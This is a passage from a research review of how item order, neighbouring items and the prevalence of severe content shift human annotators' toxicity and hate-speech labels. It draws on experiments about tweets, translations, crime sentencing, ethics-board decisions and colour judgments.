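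The closest evidence to the tweet data comes from Langenkamp's University of Oslo thesis, *When Hatred Becomes Mundane*. Langenkamp showed American participants half of a set of offensive statements, then had them rate the full set in random order on a seven-point scale. The results did not support the main prediction that participants would rate the repeated statements as less offensive than the new ones. In an alternative analysis, however, participants rated earlier statements as more offensive than later ones.

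These two findings are compatible if exposure weakens people's reactions to offensive language in general, whether or not they have seen the particular statement before. Langenkamp interprets the decline as desensitization, but fatigue or contrast could also produce it, and the analysis was not part of the study's original plan. Still, the result suggests that the decline in the tweet data is not specific to one set of batches.

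If habituation causes the decline, the size of the decline should depend on how much offensive material an annotator has read. Reading fifty tweets about gardening should cause fatigue and boredom but no habituation to hate speech.

### Contrast with earlier tweets

Contrast does not easily explain a steady decline in hate-speech labels. If annotators compare each tweet only with the one before it, a randomly ordered batch should show no trend after the first tweet, because the tweet before the 40th is, on average, no harsher than the tweet before the 4th.

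Hate-speech labels could become less frequent over a batch if annotators compare each tweet with the worst one so far, since that standard can only get harsher. On average, the worst of the first four tweets is harsher than 80% of all tweets, and the worst of the first nine is harsher than 90%. The decline should therefore be steep over the first ten tweets or so and then almost flat. A straight-line model does not distinguish this pattern from a slow, steady decline over the whole batch.

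The effect of tweet order in the 2022 experiment suggests that contrast can still be strong. Beck's dissertation treats that result as a first sign of contrast, and the decline in hate-speech labels over the batch as a separate effect of time on the task, such as fatigue or learning.

Grouping tweets can also change labels without fatigue. When Reiter and colleagues gave language models six tweets per prompt instead of one, the share of tweets labeled offensive fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points. The hate-speech rate rose in three models and fell in four. These results do not predict how people will label tweets, but they show that a change in labels within a batch does not by itself mean the annotator is tired.

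### The case for burden

Beck and colleagues lean toward fatigue or boredom, which they group together as burden, as the explanation for the decline. They reason that contrast or a similar mechanism would not explain the differences between layouts, while the workload was the same in every layout, with two judgments on each of 50 tweets. They also note that annotators in the one-screen layout clicked through 50 screens instead of 100, yet their decline was not clearly different. The number of tweets may therefore matter more than the number of screens.

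This argument is weak, as they partly recognize by calling it a possible interpretation. Random noise would also produce differences without a pattern. And because the workload hardly varied, the experiment could not show whether burden matters less when the workload is lighter.

The lower label rates in the second pass of the two-pass layouts are somewhat better evidence. Both groups of annotators judged the same tweets, so chance differences between tweets cannot explain the gaps of 4.6 points for offensive language and 1.7 for hate speech. A steady decline at the slopes above would lower the rates by 4.5 and 2.9 points over 50 places. That is very close to the observed gap for offensive language, and in the same direction but larger than the observed gap for hate speech.

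If annotators were getting tired, the rates of both labels should have kept falling during the second pass. The hate-speech rate did fall, by 5.8 points, but the offensive-language rate barely changed (0.8 points). By then, the annotators had also considered a different question for 50 tweets, which may have changed what they meant by "offensive".

### An experiment that could separate them

The fixed order is the main obstacle to measuring how labels change with position, because no tweet appeared early for some annotators and late for others. The same number of labels would have been more than enough if the order had been randomized separately for each annotator. If two labels of one tweet correlate at 0.3 and annotators drift at similar rates, comparing labels of the same tweet at different positions would reduce the error on the hate-speech slope from 0.00034 to about 0.00013.

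That would settle whether position matters, but not why. To find out, an experimenter could choose a set of borderline test tweets and vary what comes before them in two ways: how many tweets, and how harsh they are. The explanations then predict different changes in how often annotators call the test tweets hateful, compared with annotators who first read ten mild tweets:

| Before the test tweets | Fatigue | Habituation | Contrast |
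|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harsh tweets | No change | Small fall | Clear fall |
| 50 mild tweets | Fall | No change | No change |
| 50 harsh tweets | Fall | Larger fall | Clear fall |

Two additions would help where the predictions overlap. Some annotators could read a few mild tweets between the harsh ones and the test tweets, which should weaken contrast with the latest items but preserve most of the habituation. Others could spend the same amount of time sorting harmless tweets by topic. If this second group then judges the test tweets like fresh annotators, the problem is monotony. If they judge them like people who have labeled 50 mild tweets for hate speech, the problem is probably effort. The experimenter should also record the time spent on each tweet.

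Repeating a few tweets without telling the annotators would show whether individuals change their minds. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) includes a check of this kind, although its two annotators were judging whether a figure of speech in research papers was annoying. They saw the items in random order with 80 hidden repeats; one kept the same label on 61 of them and the other on 67. The few changes into and out of "annoying" were roughly balanced. One annotator used "annoying" more in the second batch (10.0% of recent items, up from 5.6% in the first), which was labeled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so a single line fitted through both would have wrongly suggested gradual drift.

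Annotators remember a shocking tweet, so when it reappears as a hidden repeat, they may give the same answer to be consistent, which would hide a real shift in their judgment. Unremarkable borderline tweets would make better repeats, with their appearances spaced far apart.

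## How the previous item changes the next rating

Even without fatigue, annotators may rate a comment differently depending on the item just before it. Mathur and colleagues tested for this in four sets of crowdsourced judgments: whether one sentence follows from another (textual entailment), which of two events happened first, the emotions in news headlines, and the quality of translations. None of the sets covered toxicity. The same test would work on harm labels, but the effect could differ in size and even direction.

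### Comparing each rating with the one before

Let $Y_{j,t}$ be the rating that annotator $j$ gives to the $t$-th item in a batch, and let $G_t$ be that item's true value, such as an expert's label. The model is

$$Y_{j,t} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{j,t-1} + \beta_2 G_t + \eta_{j,t}$$

Here $\beta_2$ measures how closely ratings follow the true value, and $\eta_{j,t}$ is random noise. The coefficient on the previous rating, $\beta_1$, should be zero if annotators judge each item on its own. A positive value means that ratings move toward the previous one, as in assimilation or anchoring, and a negative value means that they move away from it, as in contrast. For yes-or-no tasks, the team used a logistic version of the model, in which the coefficients are changes in the log-odds of a "yes".

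The model has to include the true value because neighboring items are sometimes alike. If a moderation team takes comments from one heated thread in their original order, insults will tend to follow insults. Without the true value in the model, $\beta_1$ will then be positive even if the previous comment has no effect on the annotators' ratings.

Differences in annotator severity can create the same illusion. If two annotators rate a run of comments that all deserve a 5, and the strict one gives every comment a 7 while the lenient one gives every comment a 3, each rating equals the same annotator's previous one. In the combined data, $\beta_1$ is then 1, although the previous comment influenced neither annotator. Mathur and colleagues therefore controlled for each worker's overall share of "true" labels in the yes-or-no tasks. For the translations, they rescaled each worker's scores to have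 a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

They left the current label out when calculating a worker's share of "true" labels. Including it would make independent labels appear to alternate. If we know that a worker labeled five of ten items "true", and that the previous item was one of those five, only four of the other nine can be "true". This creates a correlation of −0.11 between consecutive labels in a batch of ten. Rescaling scores by a worker's own mean has the same effect, but with 100 translations per batch the correlation is no stronger than about −0.01.

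Slow changes in an individual's strictness are harder to rule out. Someone who becomes harsher halfway through a batch will give neighboring items similar ratings without being influenced by the previous item. The team found that controlling for position in the translation data made no difference. However, that control removes only a trend that workers share, so individual drift could still account for some of a small positive coefficient, though it could not produce a negative one.

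### Results in the four tasks

The table gives $\beta_1$ for each task, with an asterisk where p < 0.05. Workers are "good" if their answers matched the experts' reasonably well or, for translations, if they passed a consistency check.

| Task | Items per batch | All workers | Good workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment | 20 | −0.102 | −0.169* |
| Event order | 10 | 0.198 | −0.567* |
| Emotion in headlines | 10 | −0.03* | −0.01 |
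| Translation quality | 100 | not reported | 0.030* |

The first two rows are in log-odds, so their sizes can't be compared with those of the last two. Among good workers, a "true" label lowered the odds that the next label was also "true" by 16% for entailment and 43% for event order. This would reduce a 50% chance of a "true" label to about 46% for entailment and about 36% for event order.

For event order, the coefficient is positive when all workers are included, although the article's text describes it as negative. Workers who clicked the same answer throughout could explain the positive value, and the coefficient became −0.511 when the team excluded them. In harm data, a few annotators who click "not toxic" fifty times in a row could likewise hide a sequential effect.

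The emotion ratings showed no clear effect among good workers. Mathur and colleagues note that workers rated six other qualities between one rating of, say, anger and the next, which may have weakened any influence of the previous headline. They also suggest that the workers classed as bad may have found the task difficult or arbitrary and so relied more on context. If so, the previous item might affect ratings of borderline harm items more than ratings of clear ones.

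The effect on translation ratings was small. If a worker's scores had a standard deviation of 25 points on the 100-point slider, a previous score 25 points higher would raise the next by less than one point. Over the batch, the coefficient fell from 0.044 to 0.015 among good workers and from 0.063 to 0.014 among moderately reliable ones. Among workers whose scores the team rejected, it was 0.179 in the first third and 0.225 in the last, so the effect did not shrink with practice. These workers' scores also followed translation quality much less closely. People who barely read an item may have little to base a score on except their previous answer.

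Comparing groups of translations gives a larger effect. Ratings differed by 0.18 standard deviations between translations that followed a high-rated one and those that followed a low-rated one. The coefficient of 0.030 predicts a gap of only about 0.07, because the means of the top and bottom thirds of a bell curve are about 2.2 standard deviations apart.

There are two likely reasons for the mismatch. For the true value of a translation, the team used the average score from workers who had all seen the same order. That average already contained any shift they shared, so the regression could detect only part of the effect, which would make 0.030 too low. The comparison of groups could make 0.18 too high because it does not control for quality. Each translation had only one predecessor, and good translations may by chance have followed other good ones slightly more often.

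Mathur and colleagues do not expect the effect to change the ranking of translation systems much, because each system's output appeared after good and bad translations at random. The scores of individual translations are less reliable, which would matter more in harm data because classifiers learn from the labels of individual comments. The team also warns that someone could lower a system's score by always placing its output after a bad translation. Someone could manipulate a safety benchmark similarly by choosing what raters see just before one model's responses. The choice between a harmless item and a horrifying one would depend on whether raters assimilate each response to the previous item or contrast the two.

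### Contrast or an expected alternation

The negative coefficients for the yes-or-no tasks look like contrast, but the gambler's fallacy could also produce them. This fallacy is the belief that a short run of random events should resemble the long run, so that after several heads a coin is "due" to land tails. An annotator who expects about half the answers to be "true" may, after giving the same answer several times in a row, lean toward the other answer before reading the next item.

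Srinivasan (2023), in *Judicial Scarring*, cites work by Chen, Moskowitz and Shue that found evidence of the gambler's fallacy among asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. The three researchers noted that a contrast effect would produce the same pattern in asylum decisions, where the judge either grants or refuses. A judge who has just granted asylum may feel that a refusal is due, or may find the next applicant's case weak by comparison.

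In Mathur and colleagues' data, the event-order task has the largest negative coefficient, and it favors the gambler's fallacy over contrast as an explanation. Contrast needs a quality that items can have more or less of, such as severity. Workers on this task only had to say which of two events came first, and it is hard to see how one pair of events could change how the next pair seemed by contrast. An expectation that answers should alternate, or a reluctance to keep clicking the same button, explains the result more naturally. The entailment task is less clear, since one sentence can follow from another more or less obviously.

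Toxicity varies in degree, so the gambler's fallacy and contrast are both plausible explanations for harm labels. An experimenter could separate them by holding the previous label constant while varying the previous item's severity. Suppose some annotators see a borderline comment after an unmistakable insult, and others see it after a death threat. Nearly everyone will label both the insult and the threat "toxic", so the gambler's fallacy predicts the same effect on the borderline comment in both groups, while contrast predicts fewer "toxic" labels after the death threat.

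Another option is to have annotators read severe material, such as a violent news report, between two items without labeling it. If the next comment then seems milder, contrast is the better explanation, because the report does not count toward the annotator's tally of toxic and harmless comments. The experimenter could also tell some annotators that a computer picked each comment independently of the others. This should weaken the gambler's fallacy if they believe and understand it, but it gives them no reason to find a comment more or less severe by comparison.

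Contrast could distort a severity scale as easily as a yes-or-no question, while the gambler's fallacy requires answers that annotators can see as a sequence of outcomes. The fallacy also depends on what annotators believe about the batch, since someone who expects one comment in three to be hateful should be less surprised by a run of harmless comments than someone who expects half to be.

### Crimes judged after other crimes

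Judging crimes is closer to harm annotation than judging grammar or translation, because people are rating how bad something is. Srinivasan describes Pepitone and DiNubile's 1976 paper, *Contrast Effects in Judgments of Crime Severity and the Punishment of Criminal Violators*, as the laboratory experiment that most closely matches his own study of sentencing, and says he found the opposite effect. His judges became harsher after a murder case, so the 1976 result was contrast, meaning that people judged a crime more mildly after a graver one.

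A master's thesis from the following year, *Effect of the Severity of Crime, Attractiveness of the Defendant* (Johnson, 1977), did not find this effect. In it, 128 female undergraduates judged an assault or a murder and then a second case, which was either the same crime or the other one. Contrast would make an assault seem milder after a murder than after another assault, and a murder seem worse after an assault than after another murder. Neither happened, and the severity of the crime being judged had by far the clearest influence on the ratings. However, the experiment also varied the defendants' attractiveness, and if the groups were equal, only 32 students judged the two crimes in any given order. It could easily have missed a moderate effect. People may also hold firm views about murder and assault, as they do about death threats, that a single earlier case will not shift.

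Rodríguez and Blanco (2016), in *Contrast effect on the perception of the severity of a criminal offence*, found a contrast effect. They gave 152 Spanish students five short descriptions of crimes, one at a time. The last was always the same violent robbery, for which students chose one of seven sentences between 12 and 36 months. Half the students first chose sentences for four fairly serious crimes, ending with a negligent homicide, while the other half did so for four milder ones, including a threat and a road safety offense.

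Students who had seen the serious crimes chose 12 or 16 months for the robbery more often, and 32 or 36 months less often. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p is about 0.002, based on the published test statistic). Anchoring on numbers would have had the opposite effect, because the serious crimes carried longer sentences and the students had just been choosing among them. Some anchoring may still have occurred, but contrast must have outweighed it.

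The effect occurred even though the legal range was printed beside each crime. Written definitions for each point on a harm scale may therefore not keep ratings steady, as annotation teams often hope they will. But the experiment changed all four earlier crimes at once, so the effect may come from the crime immediately before the rated one or from the mix of all four.

Rodríguez and Blanco suggest that anchoring is more likely when people combine several pieces of information into one judgment, and contrast is more likely when they judge each piece separately. Harm annotators judge each item separately, so their ratings should show contrast if this is right. But the translation workers also rated items separately, and each score moved toward the previous one.

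Srinivasan's study of judges found another exception. He analyzed 117,915 felony sentences by 56 judges in Cook County, Illinois. He compared judges' sentences before and after they sentenced someone for first-degree murder with those of colleagues in the same courthouse who had no murderer to sentence at the time. In the ten days after the murder sentence, judges' sentences for other defendants were 97 days longer on average, an increase of 13%. Over the next 90 days, the increase averaged 37 days.

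This resembles assimilation, but Srinivasan acknowledges that the murder case may have left judges angry or afraid, or changed their beliefs about how common violent crime is. He also treats the sentences as statistically independent, although many come from the same judge after the same murder, so the estimates may be less certain than they look. The effect may also be specific to the most recent grave case. Leibovitch (2017), in *Punishing on a Curve*, found that Pennsylvania judges who happened to start with milder caseloads later gave longer sentences, so a single case and the general mix of cases may affect sentences in opposite directions.

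Similarity between consecutive items may help explain why some studies find contrast and others assimilation. In Cook County, the increase was 186 days larger for defendants of the same race as the murderer than for others. It was 211 days larger for defendants facing the more serious charges, though that difference was borderline (p = 0.053) and judges have more discretion over such sentences. Mathur and colleagues likewise describe assimilation as more likely when people focus on what two items have in common. After a racist threat, an annotator might therefore judge another remark about the same group more harshly, yet find an unrelated insult mild. None of these studies tested this on comments, but researchers could easily do so by keeping or changing the target of the abuse from one comment to the next.

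People may also change which features of an item they consider. Leibovitch describes an experiment by Rachlinski and Jourden in which people chose sentences for an outrageous fraud and a mild armed robbery with an unloaded gun. When people saw only one case, the average sentence was 12.27 years for the fraud and 6.83 for the robbery. When they saw both, the averages were 10.39 and 7.63. The averages were closer together when people saw both cases, whereas a contrast effect would have moved them apart.

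A likely reason is that people who see only the fraud compare it with other frauds and find it shocking, while people who also see a robbery notice that the fraud involved no physical danger. The same could happen when an annotator reads a very vulgar insult next to a politely worded threat. The insult may seem less serious and the threat more serious, because the comparison draws attention to physical danger rather than rudeness. A regression that represents the previous item only by a single severity score would miss this effect.

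Results are mixed, and researchers have started from opposite predictions. Johnson expected contrast, while Evans and Scott (1984), in *Effects of Item Order on the Perceived Seriousness of Crime*, expected a crime's perceived seriousness to shift toward that of the preceding offense. Evans and Scott also criticized earlier research for concluding that order had no effect after moving just one offense among three places in a questionnaire. They moved several, including violent, property, white-collar and morals offenses. Harm studies need similar variety because a result for one comment may depend on what it has in common with its neighbors.

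### From subjectivity to toxic comments

Annotators sometimes notice the effect themselves. One told Gailit and colleagues that a run of subjective texts may have made the next ones seem more objective. This is consistent with a contrast effect, but an annotator who starts looking for objectivity after such a run may also feel that an objective text is due, which would be the gambler's fallacy.

The annotator was trying to explain why some ratings had changed. Two annotators had rated 250 of the texts again after four months, and their new scores correlated only moderately with their old ones (0.58 and 0.42). This is limited evidence of a context effect because the team had chosen 220 of these texts for the sharp disagreement in their original ratings. Many of the first scores were therefore probably unusual, and second scores would tend to be closer to normal even without any influence from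 neighboring texts.

The two annotators also agreed more in the second round, with a correlation of 0.68. Each annotator saw the texts in a separate random order, so context effects should have pushed their scores apart. They may have done so to some extent, but other changes clearly had a stronger effect. If the survey software saved the order, a better test would be to run the regression on these ratings, using the other annotators' average as the true value. Because the orders were separate, that average would not contain a shift caused by a shared previous text, unlike the average for the translations.

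For hate speech, the closest test of the preceding item's effect is a 2022 experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues. Annotators called the same tweets hateful 18 percentage points less often after more hateful tweets than after less hateful ones. This shift is in the direction of contrast and larger than those for entailment or event order. But a whole group of tweets came before the target group, so it is unclear whether the shift came from the last tweet or the general mix, and whether it reflects contrast or the gambler's fallacy.

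The later five-layout tweet data would allow a quick first look at the effect of the previous tweet alone. The original corpus labels could serve as the true values, since they predate the new batches. The remaining weakness is that each tweet has only one predecessor, and similar tweets may be next to each other by chance.

Randomizing the preceding comment would solve this. Annotators could label the same ordinary comments, then one comment drawn at random from a set of greetings, crude insults and death threats, and then a borderline comment. If half of the annotators would normally call the borderline comment toxic, an 80% chance of detecting a shift as large as the one for event order would require about 200 labels after each type of preceding comment. Detecting a shift as small as the one for entailment would require about 2,200.

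## Ratings when severe items become rare

The overall mix of a batch can shift ratings even when no single neighbor stands out. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found that people widen a category to include borderline cases when its clear instances become rare. Their seven experiments used colored dots, faces and research proposals. The proposals are closest to harm annotation because participants had to decide how much harm or deception is acceptable.

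### Judging research proposals

The team wrote 381 short proposals for experiments on people and had 361 online raters judge whether researchers should be allowed to carry them out. It then sorted the proposals by average rating into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ethical proposal asked participants to list cities they would like to visit. An ambiguous one gave them a plant that was described as an itching remedy but would actually make them itch. An unethical one asked them to lick frozen feces. Within each category, the team kept the proposals on which raters agreed most. Most raters therefore found the ambiguous proposals middling, whereas borderline comments in harm datasets often split annotators into opposing camps.

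In the next study, 84 Harvard students played members of an ethics board. Each approved or rejected 240 proposals, one at a time and with no time limit. They knew the mix might vary but got no feedback on whether their decisions were right. For half the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the other half, the share was 33.3% over the first 96 proposals, then fell to 25%, 16.6% and 8.3% for 24 proposals each. Over the last 72 it was about 4%, or roughly three proposals.

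Clearly ethical proposals probably replaced the missing unethical ones. The team had 113 ethical and 80 ambiguous proposals to draw on. If a third of the sequence stayed ambiguous throughout, a student in the decreasing group would have seen each of these once, plus 47 unethical proposals, for a total of exactly 240. The last 48 would then contain about 30 ethical proposals, 16 ambiguous ones and two unethical ones.

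Students in the decreasing group rejected ambiguous proposals more often in their last 48 decisions than in their first 48, while students in the stable group did not. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (z = 4.98). Levari and colleagues plot the rejection rates as curves and do not give a single figure for the shift. Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020) used the same task in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*. They give the example of one borderline proposal, which 33% of young adults rejected early on and 50% rejected at the end.

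The design avoids the main problem with Beck and colleagues' tweet batches, in which everyone saw the same tweet in the same position. Here the order of proposals was random for each student, so the worst ambiguous proposals could not have come late for everyone. Fatigue and practice are also poor explanations, because the stable group made as many decisions without becoming stricter.

The gambler's fallacy could still have raised the rejection rate after a long run of approvals, and so could a feeling that a board member who approves everything isn't doing the job. The proposal experiment can't rule out either explanation, although one of the dot experiments provides some evidence against the gambler's fallacy.

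### Faces, dots and warnings

The experiment with faces gave the same result. Forty-eight students judged whether each of 800 computer-generated faces was a threat. When the share of faces from the threatening half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, students began to call faces threatening that they had earlier called harmless.

In the five experiments with dots, students judged whether dots ranging from purple to blue were blue. As blue dots became rare, students called more purplish dots blue. The effect did not clearly differ between gradual and sudden declines. When blue dots instead rose from 6% to 50%, students called fewer purplish dots blue. This reversal matters for harm datasets because teams often deliberately increase the share of toxic comments.

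Levari and colleagues tested warnings and payment only with dots. In one experiment, they told students that blue dots would become less common, and the students still widened their category of blue. This counts against the idea that the category widened simply because students expected blue dots to keep coming.

In another experiment, some students were told to give the same answer whenever they saw the same dot again, and some of these were also offered the chance of a $10 bonus for consistency. Both groups' judgments still shifted. The coefficient for the shift, compared with the stable group, was 22.0 without the instruction, 27.8 with the instruction and 15.3 with the instruction and the bonus. The bonus may have reduced the shift, but with 91 students in four groups, the differences may partly reflect which students were in each group. One reason to suspect this is that the shift was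 larger with the instruction alone than without it, and it would be odd if asking people to be consistent made them less so.

Guidelines for harm annotation might still work despite these results, because an annotator can compare a comment with a written definition or examples, while a student asked to be consistent could rely only on a memory of similar shades. But a definition such as "language that demeans a group" leaves room for interpretation, and the legal sentencing ranges in Rodríguez and Blanco's experiment did not prevent contrast.

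### Range and rank

Range-frequency theory predicted such shifts long before Levari and colleagues observed them. The psychologist Allen Parducci developed it in the 1960s to explain how people rate weights, sizes and other quantities. As Parducci explains in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, a judgment is a compromise between an item's place in the range of its context and its rank among the items there:

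$$J_i = wR_i + (1-w)F_i$$

$R_i$ is item $i$'s position between the mildest item (0) and the most severe (1). $F_i$ is its rank, expressed as the share of the other items that are milder. The weight $w$, also between 0 and 1, sets how much $R_i$ counts relative to $F_i$. Multiplying $J_i$ by 4 and adding 1 converts it to a rating from 1 to 5.

Take a comment with a severity of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and suppose range and rank count equally ($w = 0.5$). One annotator sees it in a mostly mild batch and another in a mostly severe one:

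| Severities in the batch | Range value | Rank value | Judgment | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, **5**, 6, 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 3.6 |
| 0, 4, **5**, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 2.4 |

Both batches run from 0 to 10, and the comment is halfway along the range in each. But eight of the ten other comments are milder than it in the first batch, and only two are in the second. This difference alone lowers its rating by 1.2 points.

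The shift also changes how much abuse the team appears to find. Suppose the team counts a comment as toxic if its rating is at least 3. Four comments in the mild batch will then count as toxic, including one with a severity of 4. Seven will count as toxic in the severe batch, all with a severity of at least 7. A fixed cutoff at severity 5 would have given three toxic comments in the mild batch and nine in the severe batch. The labels therefore show a difference of three comments between the batches, half the real difference of six.

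Under this theory, a single extreme comment, such as a death threat, makes all the milder comments in a batch seem less severe, wherever it appears. If another 6 replaces the 10 in the mild batch, the comment with severity 5 lies five-sixths of the way along the range, and its rating rises from 3.6 to 4.3.

Parducci tested the theory in 1968 with small sums of money. Participants turned over cards, won a few cents each time and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. Everyone won 14 cents per card on average. For one group, winnings ranged from 1 to 21 cents and were mostly near the top of that range. For the other, they ranged from 7 to 27 cents and were mostly near the bottom. The first group's average rating was 4.5 and the second group's was 3.4. With equal weights, the theory had predicted 4.5 and 3.5.

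Parducci also compares ratings in ten pairs of contexts, taken from experiments on money, squares, sweetness and other qualities. In every pair, people rated the same item, near the middle of the range, lower when most of the other items were high. The differences ranged from 11% to 42% of the rating scale, with a median of about 20%, or about 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The 1.2-point gap in the worked example is therefore plausible but larger than usual, as expected with such lopsided batches.

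The same pattern appears in moral judgments. In Parducci's *The Relativism of Absolute Judgments* (1968), students judged the same misdeeds more harshly in a list of mostly mild acts than in a list of mostly severe ones. Birnbaum (1972), in *Morality Judgments*, had 81 other students rate 16 of the acts from that article one at a time on a nine-point scale, with 9 as the worst rating. Keeping a dime from a phone booth averaged 1.2, pocketing a waitress's tip 5.2 and poisoning a neighbor's barking dog 8.1. Ratings of the stolen tip had a standard deviation of 2.0, compared with 0.7 for the dime and 1.5 for the dog. Context can change ratings most for misdeeds in the middle of the scale, because those ratings can move in either direction.

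Range-frequency theory also fits the ethics experiment. Early on, a proposal in the middle of the ambiguous group was worse than half of the others. If the proportions above are right, it was worse than 79% of the last 48 proposals. The few remaining unethical proposals kept the range about the same. If range and frequency are weighted equally, the proposal's rating would rise by 0.15, or about one-seventh of the scale.

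### Recent items and recent answers

If rank causes the shift, a suitable change in range should cancel it. In a batch with severities from 0 to 6, a comment with a severity of 3 gets a rating of 3.0 when half of the others are milder. When severe comments become rare, so that 70% of the others are milder, its rating rises to 3.4. But if the worst comment also has a severity of 10 instead of 6, the comment with a severity of 3 is only 30% of the way along the range, and its rating returns to 3.0.

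Levari tested this idea in a 2022 study, *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change*. According to Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), he extended the range of the rare category as it became rarer, which reduced or eliminated the shift. This is the most direct evidence that range-frequency theory explains the shift. It also suggests that including a few very severe items could keep annotators' standards steady, though nobody seems to have tried this with harm labels.

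Wilson offers a different explanation in *Sequential choice effects predict prevalence-induced concept change* (2018). He argues that the effects of recent items and recent answers are enough to produce the shift. His model, as Devine and colleagues describe it, can be written as

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \beta_0 + \beta_f f_t - \beta_F F_t + \beta_C C_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of calling the current item unethical (or toxic) and $f_t$ is the item's own severity. $F_t$ is a weighted sum of the severity of earlier items, and $C_t$ is a weighted sum of earlier answers, with recent ones counting most in both. With positive coefficients, severe items make the next one seem milder, while earlier answers make the same answer more likely.

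Suppose $F_t$ falls from 5 to 2 as severe items become rare, and $\beta_F$ is 0.3. The log-odds of a "toxic" label then rise by 0.9, which raises a borderline comment's chance of that label from 50% to 71%. But most recent answers have now been "not toxic", and annotators tend to repeat their recent answers. If this tendency lowers the log-odds by 0.3, the chance is 65%. The "toxic" category widens as long as the effect of earlier items is stronger than the effect of earlier answers.

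In this account, a change in prevalence triggers no special process. Wilson estimated the two effects from judgments at a constant prevalence and used them to predict how far judgments would shift when prevalence fell. If he is right, a team could use a batch with a stable mix to estimate the risk of such a shift before changing how it samples comments.

Under this model, the small effects that Mathur and colleagues found in crowdsourced ratings may also have a different explanation. Their analysis did not separate the effect of the previous item from the effect of the previous answer, so a coefficient near zero might reflect two sizable effects that cancel out. Those effects could stop canceling out when the mix of items in the batch changes.

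Levari's result with the extended range is harder for Wilson's model to explain. If severe items make up 6% of a sequence and each becomes four points more severe, the average severity rises by only 0.24 points. The model would then predict that the shift should shrink slightly rather than disappear, unless people give extreme items extra weight. Range-frequency theory predicts a larger change because a new maximum alters the relative position of every other item.

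Other evidence does not distinguish between the two kinds of explanation. Mühlbauer's *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* replicated the shift in color judgments in two experiments. Both range-frequency theory and a model in which people adjust their threshold from one item to the next could predict the shift's size and timing. The mix of colors also affected how similar people judged colors to look when they did not name a category. This suggests that at least part of the shift is in how people see the colors, not only in how they use the word "blue". In *Swiping colors in virtual reality*, shifting the mean and range of the colors also moved the border between categories, but only part of the way.

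Albrecht and Spektor trained a small recurrent neural network, which processes items in sequence and carries over some information from earlier ones, to sort numbers between 0 and 1 into a high and a low category. High numbers were common in the first half of the training sequence and rare in the second. On a test set with few high numbers, the network correctly identified almost all the low numbers but only 61% of the high ones. They describe this as the reverse of the human effect and argue that learning from a sequence is not enough to produce the human effect.

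However, the reversal may not be real. The training labels follow a curve under which numbers near 0.5 can get either label. If the labels are random draws from this curve, some numbers just below 0.5 will be labeled "high" by chance. About 155 of the 999 test items should then have that label, and a network with a fixed boundary at 0.5 would identify about 60% of them. Albrecht and Spektor report 161 such items, of which the network identified 61%. So the network did not widen the rare category, but there is little evidence that it narrowed the category either.

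The network also learned from correct labels, whereas the students in the human experiments received none. Albrecht and Spektor note that the shift can reverse when people receive such feedback, so the simulation is only weak evidence against Wilson's account of people judging without it.

### How far to trust the effect

All seven of the original experiments were small and used Harvard students. The dot experiments had between 21 and 91 participants after exclusions, and the ethics experiment had about 42 in each group. But each person made hundreds of judgments, so the samples provide more information than their size suggests. They provide less evidence about how much the effect varies between people, or whether it applies to older people or online workers.

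Devine and colleagues compared 60 adults aged 18 to 35 with 60 adults aged 60 or over. In the dot task, for example, the share of young adults who called a 33% blue dot blue rose from 19% to 73% as clear blue dots became rare. Among older adults, it rose from 30% to 58%. In the ethics task, the shift was significant only for the younger group, and the difference between the age groups was also significant (p = 0.0004).

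Older adults tended to repeat their previous answers more in the dot task, which should weaken the shift under Wilson's model. They also took longer to respond. Devine and colleagues point out that the shift in the original experiments was also smallest for the ethics task, where about five seconds passed between items, compared with less than one second in the dot task. If the influence of earlier items fades with time, the shift may be smaller in harm annotation, where annotators often spend several seconds or more on each text, as the Setswana annotators did. But the tasks differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

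Confidence may matter as well. *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Ammalainen and Eppinger, 2026) reports a preregistered study in which 81 participants sorted two kinds of fictional characters. For one group, the target kind fell from 50% to 10% of the items. Participants who had been more confident before the drop were less likely to mistake the other kind for the target afterwards. Training that gives annotators a firm idea of the category might therefore help, but the study did not manipulate confidence. People with a clearer idea of the category may have been both more confident and more accurate.

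The effect also seems to depend on the subject. *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin* (Dolan, 2022) describes experiments in which women's idea of a normal body weight shifted when they saw mostly thin bodies. Albrecht and Spektor cite a follow-up in which young men's judgments shifted with the prevalence of muscular bodies but not thin ones, and suggest that social expectations may determine where the effect appears. If so, annotators might hold a steady standard for a well-known slur but not for sarcasm about a religious group.

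FORRT, an open-science organization, uses its page *Prevalence-induced concept change* to invite researchers to replicate the 2018 study. In March 2026, the psychologist Lukas Röseler wrote there that he had reproduced the results of the first dot experiment from the original data, but that a student he supervised had failed to replicate the experiment with online participants. His comment does not mention the sample size or how closely the participants paid attention, so the failure does not outweigh the successful replications. It is still the most worrying report for annotation, because most harm annotators work online, often with distractions that a laboratory removes. It would be useful to know whether the effect holds under those conditions.

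The shift is well supported for young adults who make quick judgments in a laboratory. There is less evidence for moral judgments, but it includes two experiments with the ethics task and fits Parducci's older results. The size of the shift in harm annotation is unknown.

### Enriched datasets and filtered queues

No one seems to have tested directly whether changing the prevalence of toxic comments changes the labels of borderline ones, so the effect on harm data can only be inferred. The closest evidence comes from a 2022 experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, in which annotators gave tweets fewer hate-speech labels after seeing more hateful ones. That fits range-frequency theory, but the immediately preceding tweet alone might explain it.

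Toxic comments are rare in most ordinary samples, so teams often enrich their datasets by searching for slurs or selecting comments that an existing classifier scores highly. If half of a batch is then openly hateful, annotators will probably rate borderline insults more mildly than they would in an ordinary feed. A classifier trained on these labels would be too lenient with such insults in everyday comments.

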